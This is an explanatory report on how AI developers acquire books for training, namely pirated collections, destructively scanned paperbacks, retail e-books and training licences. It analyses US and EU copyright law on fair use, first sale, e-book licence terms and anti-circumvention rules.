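# Licensed e-books or scanned paper: how AI developers obtain books for training, and whether digital licences could replace print copies

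## Four ways to get a book into a training set

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI build these programs by training them on a very large collection of existing writing, called the training set. Books are among the most valuable parts of it. To train on a book, a developer needs a copy. Most books are in copyright, so the developer usually also needs either permission or a legal basis for using the book without it.

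A developer can download the book from a shadow library (an online collection of books copied and shared without permission), buy a paper copy and scan it, buy the consumer e-book, or pay for a licence to train on the text. In the United States, the buyer of a paper book owns that copy, while the buyer of an e-book usually gets only a contractual permission to read it. This may help explain why technology companies have been buying old paperbacks, cutting off the spines and scanning the pages, even though a digital edition is often on sale.

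### Why developers want books

Training starts with a network of billions of numbers, the model's weights, which are random at first. Software splits each text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number), has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. In an example from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), which uses a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, the adjustment raises the probability of "people" after "there are few". This process repeats across the whole training set.

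Developers cut a book into chunks and feed them to the model in random order. *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 900-page book of 400,000 words, which would make about 50 chunks, so part of chapter 9 might come before chapter 1.

Most training text comes from the web. About two-thirds of the data for Meta's early language models, Llama 1 and Llama 2, came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors. Books can still make up a large share. The Copyright Office cites a model that Google researchers trained in 2022 on more than two billion documents. Only four million of them were books, but these made up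 about a fifth of the data.

Books attract developers partly because they are long. A novel or a history keeps to one style and structure for hundreds of pages, and an expert witness for Meta described books as "long but consistent". Developers use such text to train a model to work with long passages at once. Books are also edited. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the authors' suit *Bartz v. Anthropic*, that Anthropic came to value books most highly for "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of". Books also hold material that the web lacks. Tarkowski and colleagues point out that the web covers a few decades of writing while books cover centuries, and that the vast majority of books do not exist in digital form.

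Experiments support part of this. *Stacked from One* (2026) compared models trained with and without Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, and found that those trained without it predicted test text less well. The paper suggests that the professional quality of the writing may be the reason. But removing Books3 also removes many long documents, so the comparison cannot separate quality from length. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) has a cleaner test of length. It generated synthetic textbooks and trained models on them either whole or split into sections, and the whole books gave better results (p = 0.0019). The synthetic textbooks also did better than natural books, though the statistical evidence was weaker (p = 0.044). Developers may therefore be able to generate some of what they now get from published books.

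Judge Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without books, but that it would have had to spend more on staff writers, on engineers to improve bad examples, and on computing.

Out-of-copyright books meet only some of the need. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes a long-document training mix in which about a tenth of the text is public-domain books. The developers kept only books from after 1900, to limit the mismatch with the rest of their data. When Tarkowski and colleagues wrote in 2024, the US public domain covered everything from before 1929. The cutoff moves forward one year each January, so a developer who wants recent books has to deal with copyright.

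### What copyright reserves and what fair use permits

Section 106 of the US Copyright Act, which appears with its legislative history in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, lists a copyright owner's exclusive rights. The two that matter most for books are the reproduction right, which covers making copies, and the distribution right, which covers selling, renting or lending copies to the public. Each can be infringed separately. In the House report's example, a printer infringes by reproducing copies without selling them, and a retailer infringes by selling them without having taken part in the printing. The distribution right over a particular copy ends once the copyright owner has sold it, but the reproduction right continues, and training involves a lot of copying. Anthropic's engineers made a working copy of each book they selected, then a cleaned copy without page numbers and headers,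 then a tokenised copy, which they copied repeatedly during training. Even a developer who has paid for a book therefore needs permission, or an exception, for the copying that follows.

In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a defence in section 107 of the Copyright Act. A court considers (1) the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial, (2) the nature of the copyrighted work, (3) how much of the work was used, and (4) the effect on the work's market or value. The court weighs the factors together, case by case, and the defendant bears the burden of proof. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the first factor favoured Meta, the second weighed against it but carried little weight, and the third favoured Meta even though it had copied entire books, because models work better with more high-quality material.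 The Supreme Court once called the fourth factor "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use". The EU instead has a text and data mining exception that lets companies copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. Japan has a similar exception without the opt-out.

### One title, four routes

Kirk Wallace Johnson's non-fiction book *The Feather Thief* is a useful example because Johnson was a plaintiff in *Bartz* and the court record shows that his book was obtained in two of these ways.

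The first way was to download books from shadow libraries. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded Books3 and copies of two larger pirate collections, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. Together they held more than seven million copies of books, including four of *The Feather Thief*. Neither Johnson nor his publisher received anything. The files were e-books or scans in formats such as .pdf, .txt and .epub, so Anthropic did not have to digitise them. A developer needs the copyright owner's permission for this copying, or a successful fair-use defence. Downloading by torrent can also raise a problem under the distribution right, because torrent software may upload pieces of a file to other users while it downloads. Meta and the *Kadrey* plaintiffs disputed how much Meta had uploaded when it torrented its books.

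Anthropic later bought *The Feather Thief* on paper. From 2024 it spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. The sale of a new copy pays the bookseller and the publisher and normally earns the author a royalty, but the sale of a used copy pays only the bookseller. Anthropic's contractors used destructive scanning: they stripped the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF with page images and machine-readable text. A developer needs no permission to buy a book, cut it up or discard it, but scanning is reproduction, so the developer again depends on fair use. Judge Alsup accepted that defence in June 2025 for the books Anthropic had bought. Other companies may be doing the same. *Amazon Is Reportedly Buying and Destroying Books to Feed Its AI* (Gonzales, 2026) describes one such programme, and *Used booksellers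 see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports similar suspicions among second-hand booksellers.

Suppose a developer bought the e-book of *The Feather Thief* instead. The retailer, the publisher and Johnson would each get a share of the price. The file would hold the publisher's own text, free of scanning errors, but it would still need some work. For The Pile, an open training set from 2020, researchers had to modify a conversion tool so that chapters matched the table of contents and tables came out correctly. The greater difficulty is legal. Tarkowski and colleagues note that almost every digital book now comes with contract terms, which often explicitly restrict text and data mining or AI uses. The usual view in the United States is that such terms override fair use. Large publishers also generally put DRM, technical locks that limit copying,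 on their e-books. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act forbids breaking these locks, with narrow exceptions, even for an otherwise lawful purpose. So the developer needs the copyright owner's permission or a court's finding of fair use, and must also comply with the seller's contract and the rule against breaking locks. With paper, normally only the first requirement applies.

The fourth route is a training licence, under which the developer pays a rights holder for permission to train on a book and can receive a clean digital file. It can be hard to find out who holds the rights. Johnson and a company he set up own the copyright in *The Feather Thief*, so a publisher could license it for training only if his contract had given the publisher that right. The evidence in the *Kadrey* case was that publishers generally did not hold training rights, that individual authors did, and that no organisation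 existed to license them collectively. Publishers that did hold the rights held them only for particular regions. Meta and Anthropic both opened talks with publishers and then dropped them.

### Two meanings of "licence"

In discussions of AI and books, the word "licence" often refers to two different contracts. A reader accepts an e-book licence when buying a title for a phone or e-reader, and a library accepts one in order to lend the title. This licence is a standard form that costs about as much as a book (libraries have their own terms) and permits reading but not training. A training licence is a separate agreement between a developer and a rights holder (an author, a publisher or an agent for either). They negotiate the price, the titles and what the developer may do with them.

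The suggestion that AI companies should "just license the e-books" could mean buying a retail copy of each title or buying a training licence. A retail copy has a modest price, but the developer may have no right to copy the file. A training licence gives the developer that right, but only somebody who holds the right and wants to sell it can provide one. An open licence, such as the Creative Commons licences that some authors attach to their work, is closer to a training licence that the author grants to everyone in advance. But few books have an open licence, and conditions such as attribution are hard to meet in training.

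### What it would take to replace paper

Licences could replace print copies if a developer that now buys and scans books could switch to licences and be about as well off. That depends on five tests, and the results of each may be very different for an e-book licence and a training licence.

Coverage of titles comes first because developers need so many books. Judge Alsup noted that a developer using only books would need millions of them for each model, and that even a mixed training set would take hundreds of thousands. A developer can buy a paper book from anyone selling a copy, but to license a book for training it must identify the owner and get their agreement. Most in-copyright books are out of print or otherwise off the market, as Tarkowski and colleagues observe, and no official registry lists who owns them, so a developer may be unable to license a book even if it is willing to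 pay.

The cost of obtaining a book includes labour as well as the price of the book or licence. Google scanned about 25 million library books, which it did not have to buy, for an estimated $400 million, or roughly $16 each. For licences, the equivalent expense is negotiation. Anthropic argued in *Bartz* that bargaining with rights holders would cost more than the licences were worth to it, while the authors argued that a market could develop. Judge Alsup thought the record could support either account.

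A licence could well provide more accurate text than scanned paper. Software has to recognise the letters on a scanned page, and it makes mistakes, particularly with tables and unusual layouts. A publisher's own file avoids that step.

The test of permitted uses covers what the developer may do with the text after obtaining it. Anthropic kept its scans in a library, planned to "store everything forever" and drew different subsets for different models. A paper book normally comes with no contract, so only copyright law limits such uses. A licence could restrict use to certain models or a certain number of years, or require the developer to delete the files when the licence ends.

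Legal safety is the strongest reason to prefer a training licence, since a developer with permission does not need to win a fair use argument. The outcome of such arguments is hard to predict. Two days after Judge Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in *Kadrey* that copying protected works to train models without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances", although he ruled for Meta on the evidence before him. However, a licence protects the developer only if the licensor has the right to grant it. If a publisher sells training rights that belong to its authors, they could still bring a claim against the developer.

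## The first-sale doctrine and why it stops at digital copies

An AI developer can buy a used paperback without the agreement of the author or publisher, which it would need for a training licence. Under the first-sale doctrine, the owner of a lawful copy may resell, lend or discard it without the copyright holder's consent.

The doctrine does not cover copying, so scanning a paperback still depends on fair use. This limit affects e-books more because sending someone a file makes a new copy. People therefore generally cannot resell e-books online, and developers have no second-hand market for them like the one for paper books.

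### The rule in section 109

Under section 109(a) of the Copyright Act, "the owner of a particular copy ... lawfully made under this title", or anyone the owner authorises, may "sell or otherwise dispose of the possession of that copy" without asking the copyright holder. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 109* (2021) contains the provision and the notes from the 1976 House report that explained it.

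The rule protects only owners. Section 109(d) excludes people who got a copy from the copyright holder by rental, lease, loan or any other means without becoming its owner. In the House report's example, someone who has rented a film print cannot rent it out to others. When an e-book retailer describes its transaction as a licence, the customer may not own the copy, and so may not be protected.

The copy must also be lawfully made. Usually this means that the publisher printed it, but the copyright holder's consent is not essential. Copyright law lets record companies record some songs under a compulsory licence, which the owner cannot refuse, and buyers may resell those records. Reselling a pirated record is an infringement, so a developer cannot rely on first sale for a file from a shadow library. The House committee intended defendants who rely on first sale to prove that their copies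 were lawfully made, which should be easy for an ordinary trade paperback.

Section 109(a) limits only the distribution right, and only for the particular copy a person owns. Section 109(c) separately lets the owner display that copy to people in the same place as the copy. Owners of copies of sound recordings and software generally may not rent them out commercially, but there is no such exception for books.

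A seller can still set conditions on a book's resale by contract. According to the House report, a buyer who agrees to such conditions and then breaks them may be liable for breach of contract, but the seller cannot sue for copyright infringement. A copyright holder can sue any infringer, but a contract normally binds only the people who made it, and someone who buys the book second-hand has usually not agreed to the conditions.

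### A one-dollar novel at 89 cents

The rule began in the courts. In 1904 the Bobbs-Merrill Company obtained the copyright in a novel called *The Castaway*. In a notice below the copyright line in each book, the company set the retail price at one dollar, stated that no dealer was licensed to sell for less, and warned that it would treat a cheaper sale as an infringement. The department store R. H. Macy & Company sold the book for 89 cents. It had bought nine-tenths of its copies wholesale, at about 40 per cent below the retail price, and the rest at full price. Macy's knew about the notice, but neither the store nor the wholesalers had agreed to enforce it.

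Copyright law at the time gave the copyright owner the sole right of "vending" a book. Bobbs-Merrill argued that this included the power to set terms for later sales, as lower courts had allowed patent owners to do. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Bobbs-Merrill Co. v. Straus* (1908). It reasoned that the statute's main purpose was to secure the right to multiply copies, and that the right to sell existed to make that right effective. Bobbs-Merrill had already used its right to sell, at a price it found satisfactory. Letting it control every later sale by printing a notice would add a right that Congress had not granted.

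The company had disclaimed any argument based on contract, so the Court did not rule on what a signed agreement could have achieved. It did say that the buyer of a book may sell it again, "although he could not publish a new edition of it".

### What ownership gives an AI developer

A developer can buy paperbacks from a shop, a charity sale or a library clearing its shelves, even if the publisher refuses to deal with AI companies. It can also throw the paper away after scanning. The House report expressly lists destroying a copy among the things an owner may do.

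The first-sale doctrine does not make the scanning legal, because scanning is reproduction and section 109 does not limit the reproduction right. The House report states that the owner of a physical copy cannot reproduce the work without the copyright holder's consent, and the 1908 remark about a new edition likewise distinguishes reselling a book from reproducing it. Destroying the paper copy does not change this, because scanning has still made a second copy.

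The first-sale doctrine might also let a developer sell its scans. If a court finds that the scanning was fair use, as Judge Alsup did for the books Anthropic had bought, the scan is arguably a copy "lawfully made" that the developer owns, so the developer might be able to sell the hard drive that holds it. The Copyright Office considered the same problem with backup copies. Peters (2001), in *Statement of Marybeth Peters*, her testimony to a House subcommittee as head of the Office, said that section 109 appeared on its face to let people sell backups they had made under fair use. She thought this was contrary to what Congress intended and potentially very damaging to copyright owners. She asked Congress to rule it out, and suggested, among other options, limiting the doctrine to copies lawfully made and lawfully distributed. Congress has not made that change, and the U.S. Code's *Limitations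 on exclusive rights* still had the old wording in August 2026. A company could cite that wording to defend selling a library of scans, but it would be taking a large risk, because a court that excused scanning for one purpose could easily find that the company had made the scans for another.

### Why moving a file makes a copy

Suppose Ann sells Ben a paperback. One object changes hands, and Ann no longer has the book. If she sells him an e-book file by email instead, the steps are different:

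1. The file is on Ann's laptop. The Copyright Act defines copies as material objects, so her copy, legally, is the part of the disk that stores the file.
2. Her software reads the file and sends the data over the network.
3. Ben's computer writes the data to its own disk. This is a different object, so it is a new copy, and writing it was a reproduction.
4. Ann deletes the file from her laptop.

Again, only one copy remains at the end, but it is not the one Ann bought. Section 109 allowed her to dispose of her own copy, but it did not allow anyone to make a new one for Ben. Deleting the original at step 4 does not undo the reproduction at step 3.

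The Copyright Office adopted this analysis in 2001, in a study that Congress had ordered in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which also created section 1201. Peters told the subcommittee that section 109 does apply to digital works on physical media, so the owner of a CD, or of a floppy disk holding a lawfully downloaded work, can sell it. Section 109 does not cover sending the work over the internet, because that exercises the reproduction right even if the sender then deletes the original.

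### ReDigi's attempt to get around the problem

John Ossenmacher and Larry Rudolph founded ReDigi in 2009 to run a marketplace for used digital music, and designed its software to avoid step 3. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, describes the system in *Capitol Records, LLC et. al. v. ReDigi Inc., et. al* (2018). Users installed a program that checked that a song was a lawful purchase from Apple's iTunes store. The program then split the file into blocks of about 4,000 bytes, copied each block into temporary memory, deleted it from the user's disk and sent it to ReDigi's server, so the user's file shrank as the server's file grew. ReDigi compared this to a train moving from one station to another, with the whole file never existing in two places. When the song sold, ReDigi gave the buyer exclusive access to it, either as a download or as a stream from the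 server.

Capitol Records and other record companies sued ReDigi in January 2012, and the trial court found infringement in 2013. In 2016 it entered a final judgment for $3.5 million and barred ReDigi from operating the system. The Second Circuit affirmed in December 2018. Judge Pierre Leval wrote that storing the song on ReDigi's server or on the buyer's device created a new phonorecord and was therefore reproduction. Although ReDigi destroyed the old copy while making the new one, the court did not think it could disregard the statute for that reason.

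ReDigi also lost on fair use. It had copied whole songs without changing them and sold them to the same customers as the record companies did, mainly competing on price. The court concluded that the fourth factor, the effect on the market for the original work, "weighs powerfully against fair use". In *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, the same court later rejected a fair-use defence from a library that lent out scans of paper books.

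The court in *ReDigi* ruled only on the reproduction right. It did not decide whether ReDigi had also infringed the distribution right, whether a digital file can count as a phonorecord, or whether every transfer over the internet makes a reproduction. It also did not rule on the incidental copies that computers make for purposes that do not compete with the rights holder. The judges recognised that ReDigi had acted in good faith and had a goal that copyright law generally favours. The decision closes off one source of files for AI developers but does not settle whether copying for training is lawful.

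### Software and e-books in the EU

EU law calls the first-sale rule exhaustion, because the first sale exhausts the distribution right over that copy. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has applied it to downloaded software but not to e-books.

The software case concerned Oracle, whose customers downloaded its programs under an indefinite, non-transferable licence. UsedSoft, a German company, bought unwanted licences from those customers and resold them, and the new users downloaded the software from Oracle's website. Oracle could not stop this because, according to the CJEU's press release, *An author of software cannot oppose the resale of his 'used' licences* (2012), a company that supplies a copy for a fee, with a right to use it indefinitely, has sold that copy, whatever the licence says about transfers. Otherwise, the court reasoned in *Usedsoft Gmbh v Oracle International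 Corp* (2012), suppliers could escape the exhaustion rule just by calling a sale a licence.

The judges also resolved the copying problem that later defeated ReDigi. In the EU, too, the first sale does not exhaust the reproduction right, so the seller must make its own copy unusable. But the EU's software directive lets a lawful acquirer make whatever copies are necessary to use the program, and a contract cannot take this right away. So the new user's download was lawful. US law has no equivalent rule for the buyer of a second-hand music file or e-book.

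Tom Kabinet, a Dutch company, opened an online market for used e-books in June 2014, and two publishers' associations sued it within days. A year later it turned the service into a reading club. Members could buy an e-book for €1.75 on top of a monthly subscription of €3.99, and later for €2 plus credits. They could also donate e-books if they declared that they had not kept a copy, and Tom Kabinet watermarked each file as legally acquired.

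In *NUV v Tom Kabinet* (2019), the CJEU sided with the associations on the central point. It held that supplying an e-book by download for permanent use is "communication to the public" rather than distribution. The right of communication to the public covers making a work available online, and under the EU's general copyright directive no sale exhausts it. The court relied partly on an international treaty that limits the distribution right to tangible objects, and partly on the directive's drafting history. The *UsedSoft* ruling did not help Tom Kabinet because an e-book is not a computer program, and any software in it is only incidental to the text.

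The US and EU courts reached the same result for different reasons. In the United States, the obstacle was the reproduction right. The CJEU did not answer the Dutch court's questions about reproduction because it had already found that the distribution right, and therefore exhaustion, did not apply.

### Arguments over a digital first-sale right

Congress could change the US rule. In 1997 Congressmen Rick Boucher and Tom Campbell introduced a bill that would have let the owner of a digital copy send it to somebody else if the owner destroyed the original at the same time, an approach that became known as "forward-and-delete". Supporters told the Copyright Office that this was the digital equivalent of giving away or selling a book, and that the benefits of first sale should carry over to new technology. Libraries also worried about interlibrary loans and donated copies. Similar arguments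 returned with ReDigi, which some people praised on the grounds that copyright is supposed to balance creators' rights against the public's interests (Stris, Brannen and Geyser, 2019, *Copyright Act's Text Constrains First Sale Doctrine's Application to Digital File Resale*).

*Joint Reply Comments of Copyright Industry Organizations* (2000) argued that the bill would do more than update the old rule, because it would let people make copies, which first sale had never done. This describes the law correctly, but it does not show that the change would be bad.

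The practical objections are stronger. Nobody can easily check that a seller has deleted every copy. ReDigi's program searched the user's computer and connected devices for duplicates, but it could not find a song saved to a CD or an unconnected drive. A user could even sell a song, remove the program and download the song again from Apple for free. Better technology might close some of these gaps, but Peters doubted that the market would bear the cost of an expensive system.

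Files also do not wear out. A used paperback has creased pages and a cracked spine, so some readers will pay more for a new one. A used e-book is identical to a new one and costs almost nothing to deliver, so the CJEU expected resale to hurt authors much more than the trade in used paper does. I find this persuasive for ordinary readers, but less so for AI developers, who want only the words. A battered paperback with all its pages legible is about as useful to them as a new copy, so the used-book market already gives them a near-perfect substitute that pays the author nothing.

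Supporters of digital resale can reply that without a resale right, publishers keep control of a copy after they have been paid in full for it. The *UsedSoft* judges stressed this point. The CJEU's adviser in *Tom Kabinet*, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, acknowledged that digital business models often turn full enjoyment of a copy into a limited, conditional right to use it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Is the digital exhaustion debate really exhausted*, the court largely followed his approach in ruling against resale. The Copyright Office saw a benefit in publishers keeping this control, since they could offer a wider range of products at different prices. In 2001 it recommended no change, mainly because it had seen no convincing evidence of existing problems, but it left open the possibility that Congress might need to act later.

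A forward-and-delete law, which would let owners resell an e-book if they deleted their own copy, would give AI developers only limited help. They could buy used e-books, probably cheaply, and avoid scanning errors. But the law would permit only the copying needed for the transfer, so copying for training would still have to qualify as fair use. Most e-books would also remain unavailable second-hand unless the law overrode sellers' contracts and dealt with DRM.

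### The rule applied to four cases

The first-sale doctrine covers an ordinary used paperback because the publisher lawfully printed it, the seller owns it, and the sale transfers a single physical object. A developer can buy a million used paperbacks under the same rule.

Suppose instead that a small publisher sells a novel as an EPUB, the standard e-book format, with no DRM and with terms that make the buyer the owner of the file. Section 1201 is not a problem because there is no lock to break. The buyer still cannot email the novel to a developer, because that would make a new copy, which is why ReDigi lost. The buyer could, however, download it directly onto a memory stick and post the stick. Peters described a lawful download on a removable disk as "clearly subject to section 109", and the Second Circuit imagined a second-hand trade in thumb drives holding 50 or 100 songs each. If the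 buyer had saved the novel to a laptop first, the version on the stick would be an additional copy and would need its own legal justification. The developer would then own a lawful copy, but it would have to copy the text off the stick to train on it, which would put it in the same legal position as with a paperback. Buying the EPUB new would probably be easier.

Whether the first-sale doctrine covers a hundred novels sold on an e-reader probably depends on whether the buyer owns those copies. The Second Circuit cited a copyright treatise for the view that section 109 permits the sale of an iPod with lawfully made music files on it, and an e-reader looks similar. But in *ReDigi* nobody disputed that iTunes customers owned their copies, whereas e-book retailers usually maintain that they have granted only a licence. If they are right, the owner of the e-reader may sell the device but has no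 first-sale right in the novels. Locks that tie a book to one device or account can make the legal question irrelevant in practice. Peters found that such ties were uncommon in 2001, "at least outside the context of electronic books". A developer that bought the e-reader would normally have to break DRM to extract the text, and it could not buy e-readers containing the titles it needed in large numbers.

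The last case is a paper book with a notice against AI training. In 2024, Penguin Random House, the largest trade publisher, began adding one to new titles and backlist reprints. The Bookseller's *Penguin Random House underscores copyright protection in AI rebuff* gives the full wording. The publisher forbids using or reproducing any part of the book "for the purpose of training artificial intelligence technologies or systems" and reserves the work from the EU's text and data mining exception. It also thanks readers for not "reproducing, scanning or distributing any part of it by any means without permission".

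In the United States the notice probably changes very little. If "distributing" is meant to include reselling the book, *Bobbs-Merrill* defeats that part of the notice. The ban on training concerns copying, which copyright already reserves to the rights holder. If training on the book is fair use, the developer does not need permission, and the notice cannot remove that defence. If it is not fair use, the developer would infringe even without the notice. Penguin Random House's *PRH Joins Worldwide Coalition Condemning Unlicensed Use of Creative Works* (2024) presents the notice as a way to enforce the company's existing position that unlicensed training is infringement. The notice could matter more if it formed a contract, but a developer that buys the book from a second-hand dealer has made no agreement with the publisher, just as Macy's had made none with Bobbs-Merrill.

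The notice has more force in the EU, where a rights holder can opt out of the text and data mining exception for commercial users. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, said in Gizmodo's *Penguin Adds a Do-Not-Scrape-for-AI Page to Its Books* that the wording seemed aimed at the European market. He saw no reason for AI companies to ignore such opt-outs if they can process them at scale, and he suspected that the publisher eventually wanted to charge for training. Printed notices are hard to process because a developer may not see one until it has opened the book or scanned the page. Millions of used copies also predate the notice. Penguin Random House words its reservation to cover the work and not just the copy that carries it, but it is unclear whether that would bind a European developer holding an older printing without the notice.

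## What the buyer of an e-book gets: licence terms, technical locks and their legal force

Unlike the buyer of a used paperback, who has no agreement with the publisher, an e-book buyer has normally accepted the retailer's terms before receiving the file, which is usually locked. A developer that trained on retail e-books could therefore face claims for breach of contract and for breaking the lock, on top of any claim for infringement. Most of the US law on these claims comes from disputes over software, DVDs and websites, so applying it to e-books takes some inference.

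### What four retailers allow

Amazon's *Kindle Store Terms of Use* (2026), last updated in October, govern Kindle books and incorporate Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), the general rules for its site. Apple has a single contract for Apple Books, the App Store and its other media services. The *Terms of Sale* of Kobo, a Canadian e-book seller, date from March 2021. Google's Play Store terms (2024) for books, films and apps also bound customers to its general terms of service. Google replaced the Play Store terms in July 2026. Android Authority's *Google Play's new terms reveal something most Android users never know* (2026) highlighted changes concerning mobile data and billing dates.

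Apple also revised its contract, in September 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, customers may no longer use Apple's services, content or outputs to train or fine-tune AI models. ConductAtlas's summary is machine-written and mislabels the document as Apple Pay's, so it is weaker evidence than Apple's own wording.

| Retailer | What the customer gets | Permitted purpose | Copying and analysis | AI training |
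|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Kindle) | Books are "licensed, not sold" | "solely for your personal, non-commercial use" | No bypassing DRM; no "data mining, robots, or similar" tools | Ban covers only "AI-generated content" |
| Apple (June 2026 terms) | No "commercial or promotional use rights" | "only for personal, noncommercial purposes" | No automated process to "scrape, copy, or perform measurement, analysis, or monitoring" | Banned from September 2026, according to ConductAtlas |
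| Kobo (2021 terms) | Kobo "sells licenses to literary works" | "personal and non-commercial use" | No reproduction "in whole or in part" | No clause |
| Google Play (2024 terms) | A "non-exclusive right" to store and view copies | "personal, non-commercial use only" | No defeating security features | Ban, in Google's general terms, covers only "AI-generated content" |

These retailers' terms exclude commercial developers even without an AI clause, because copying a novel to build a product for sale is neither personal nor non-commercial. An AI clause matters more for people who could otherwise claim personal, non-commercial use, such as a hobbyist training a small model at home.

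Some of the specific clauses are narrower than they look. Amazon and Google both ban using "AI-generated content" from their services to develop machine learning models, but this does not cover a novel written by a person. Amazon's exclusion of data mining appears alongside exclusions for collecting product listings and prices, so a developer could argue that Amazon meant it for people who scrape the shop. Apple's older ban on automated "analysis" of any portion of its content comes closer to describing training.

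The terms can also change after the purchase. Amazon may amend its agreement by posting a new version, and continued use counts as acceptance. Under Google's 2024 terms, new versions would apply to past purchases, although a customer who objected could download their purchases and leave. A book bought before a retailer had an AI clause may therefore fall under one later.

The retailer can also monitor how the book is used. *The Anti-Ownership Ebook Economy*, a New York University study by Lamdan, Schultz and colleagues based on more than 30 interviews, centres on the contrast between a bookshop, whose control ends at the sale, and an e-book platform, which stays connected to the book and its reader. Kindle software sends Amazon the last page read, the titles used and log files. Amazon could therefore see a developer opening thousands of Kindle books a day, and it is entitled to close the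 developer's account.

### How US courts tell a licence from a sale

A transaction is not always a licence just because the seller calls it one. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out the leading test for distinguishing a licence from a sale in *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010). Timothy Vernor sold second-hand copies of AutoCAD, Autodesk's design program, on eBay. He had bought some of them from an architecture firm that had upgraded to a newer version and agreed to destroy the old discs. Autodesk objected, and Vernor argued that the first-sale doctrine protected him.

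The court held that a software user is a licensee, and not the owner of a copy, where the copyright owner:

1. specifies that it is granting a licence;
2. significantly restricts the user's ability to transfer the software; and
3. imposes notable restrictions on use.

Autodesk's terms did all of this. Among other things, they barred transfer without written consent and use outside the Western Hemisphere. The firm that sold Vernor the discs had never owned them, so it could not pass on ownership, and he had no first-sale defence.

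A Kindle book clearly meets the test. Amazon calls the transaction a licence, prohibits resale and lending unless Amazon indicates otherwise, and limits reading to its own software on a permitted number of devices. Amazon's general conditions also send disputes with customers to courts in King County, Washington, where a federal court would have to follow *Vernor* because it is in the Ninth Circuit.

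Other decisions look past the label. In *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), the Second Circuit held that a company owned its copies of some custom programs, even without formal title, because it had enough of an owner's ordinary powers over them. It had paid substantial sums, could keep the programs indefinitely and was free to throw them away. The Ninth Circuit itself ruled in *UMG v. Augusto* (2011) that a record company had given away promotional CDs despite a label calling them licensed, because it had posted them to people who had not asked for them and kept no control over what happened to them.

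A Kindle customer pays once and can usually keep the book for as long as they like, which resembles a sale under *Krause*. But Amazon can revoke access without a refund if the customer breaks the terms, and the customer cannot sell the copy or read it elsewhere. A court that followed *Krause* might find either a sale or a licence, while a court that followed *Vernor* would almost certainly find a licence.

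For a business that buys one e-book to train on, whether it owns or licenses the copy matters less than it would for resale. An owner may be able to resell the copy and a licensee cannot, but neither has permission to copy it for commercial purposes, so both need fair use. Ownership would help a little, since Judge Alsup's ruling for Anthropic on scanning concerned paper copies that the company had bought outright, and a licensee would find it harder to claim that it was only changing the format of its own property.

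### What section 1201 forbids

In a typical DRM system, the retailer encrypts the book's text and ties the key to a customer's account or device. The reading app uses the key to decrypt the text as it displays each page. The customer never receives the unlocked file that a training pipeline needs.

Section 1201(a)(1) makes it unlawful to circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumvention includes decrypting an encrypted work without the copyright owner's authority. Even a weak lock controls access effectively if, in ordinary operation, it requires a key or process that the copyright owner has authorised.

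Decrypting an e-book is a separate wrong from infringement. If a developer decrypts an e-book, copies the text to train a model, and persuades a court that the copying was fair use, the infringement claim fails. The claim under section 1201 concerns the earlier decryption, and the usual fair-use factors are not a test of whether that was justified.

Congress prohibited breaking a lock that controls access, but not breaking one that only prevents copying, partly so that people with lawful access could still make fair uses. Selling tools to break either kind of lock is unlawful. E-book encryption both controls access and prevents copying, so a buyer cannot get at the text to copy it without breaking the access control.

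In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software that decrypted DVDs, the Second Circuit rejected the argument that buyers may break the lock because they have already paid for access. In its view, someone who buys a DVD has authority to watch it on approved equipment, but not to decrypt it by other means. The court also held that section 1201 does not regulate what people do with a work after they break the lock. The statute preserves fair use as a defence to infringement, but the court did not read it as allowing fair use as a defence to circumvention.

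The best authority for a developer is *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage door openers. The Federal Circuit held that section 1201 prohibits circumvention only when it is reasonably related to the rights that copyright protects. On that reading, decrypting a book for a non-infringing use might be lawful. The Ninth Circuit refused to follow *Chamberlain* in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a dispute over a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. It held that the ban on circumventing access controls applies even when there is no link to infringement. It did not decide whether fair use could be a defence, because nobody in the case had raised it. In 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected a constitutional challenge to section 1201 on free speech grounds.

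So a developer can make an argument, but its prospects are poor in the two appeals courts that cover New York and California. A court may award damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. A developer that unlocked a million e-books could owe between $200 million and $2.5 billion if the court counted each book as one act. Wilful circumvention for commercial gain can also be a crime.

A developer could get round the lock by photographing the screen after the reading app has decrypted each page as usual, then extracting the text with recognition software. This is probably not circumvention, although the position is less certain for software that captures the screen directly. It would still breach a term limiting the book to personal use, and it would introduce the recognition errors that make a scanned paperback inferior to a publisher's file. The developer would therefore be bound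 by a contract and gain very little over scanning a printed copy.

### The exemption for text and data mining

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's recommendation, exempts certain uses from the ban on breaking access locks. The Librarian first granted an exemption for text and data mining in 2021, then renewed and widened it in October 2024.

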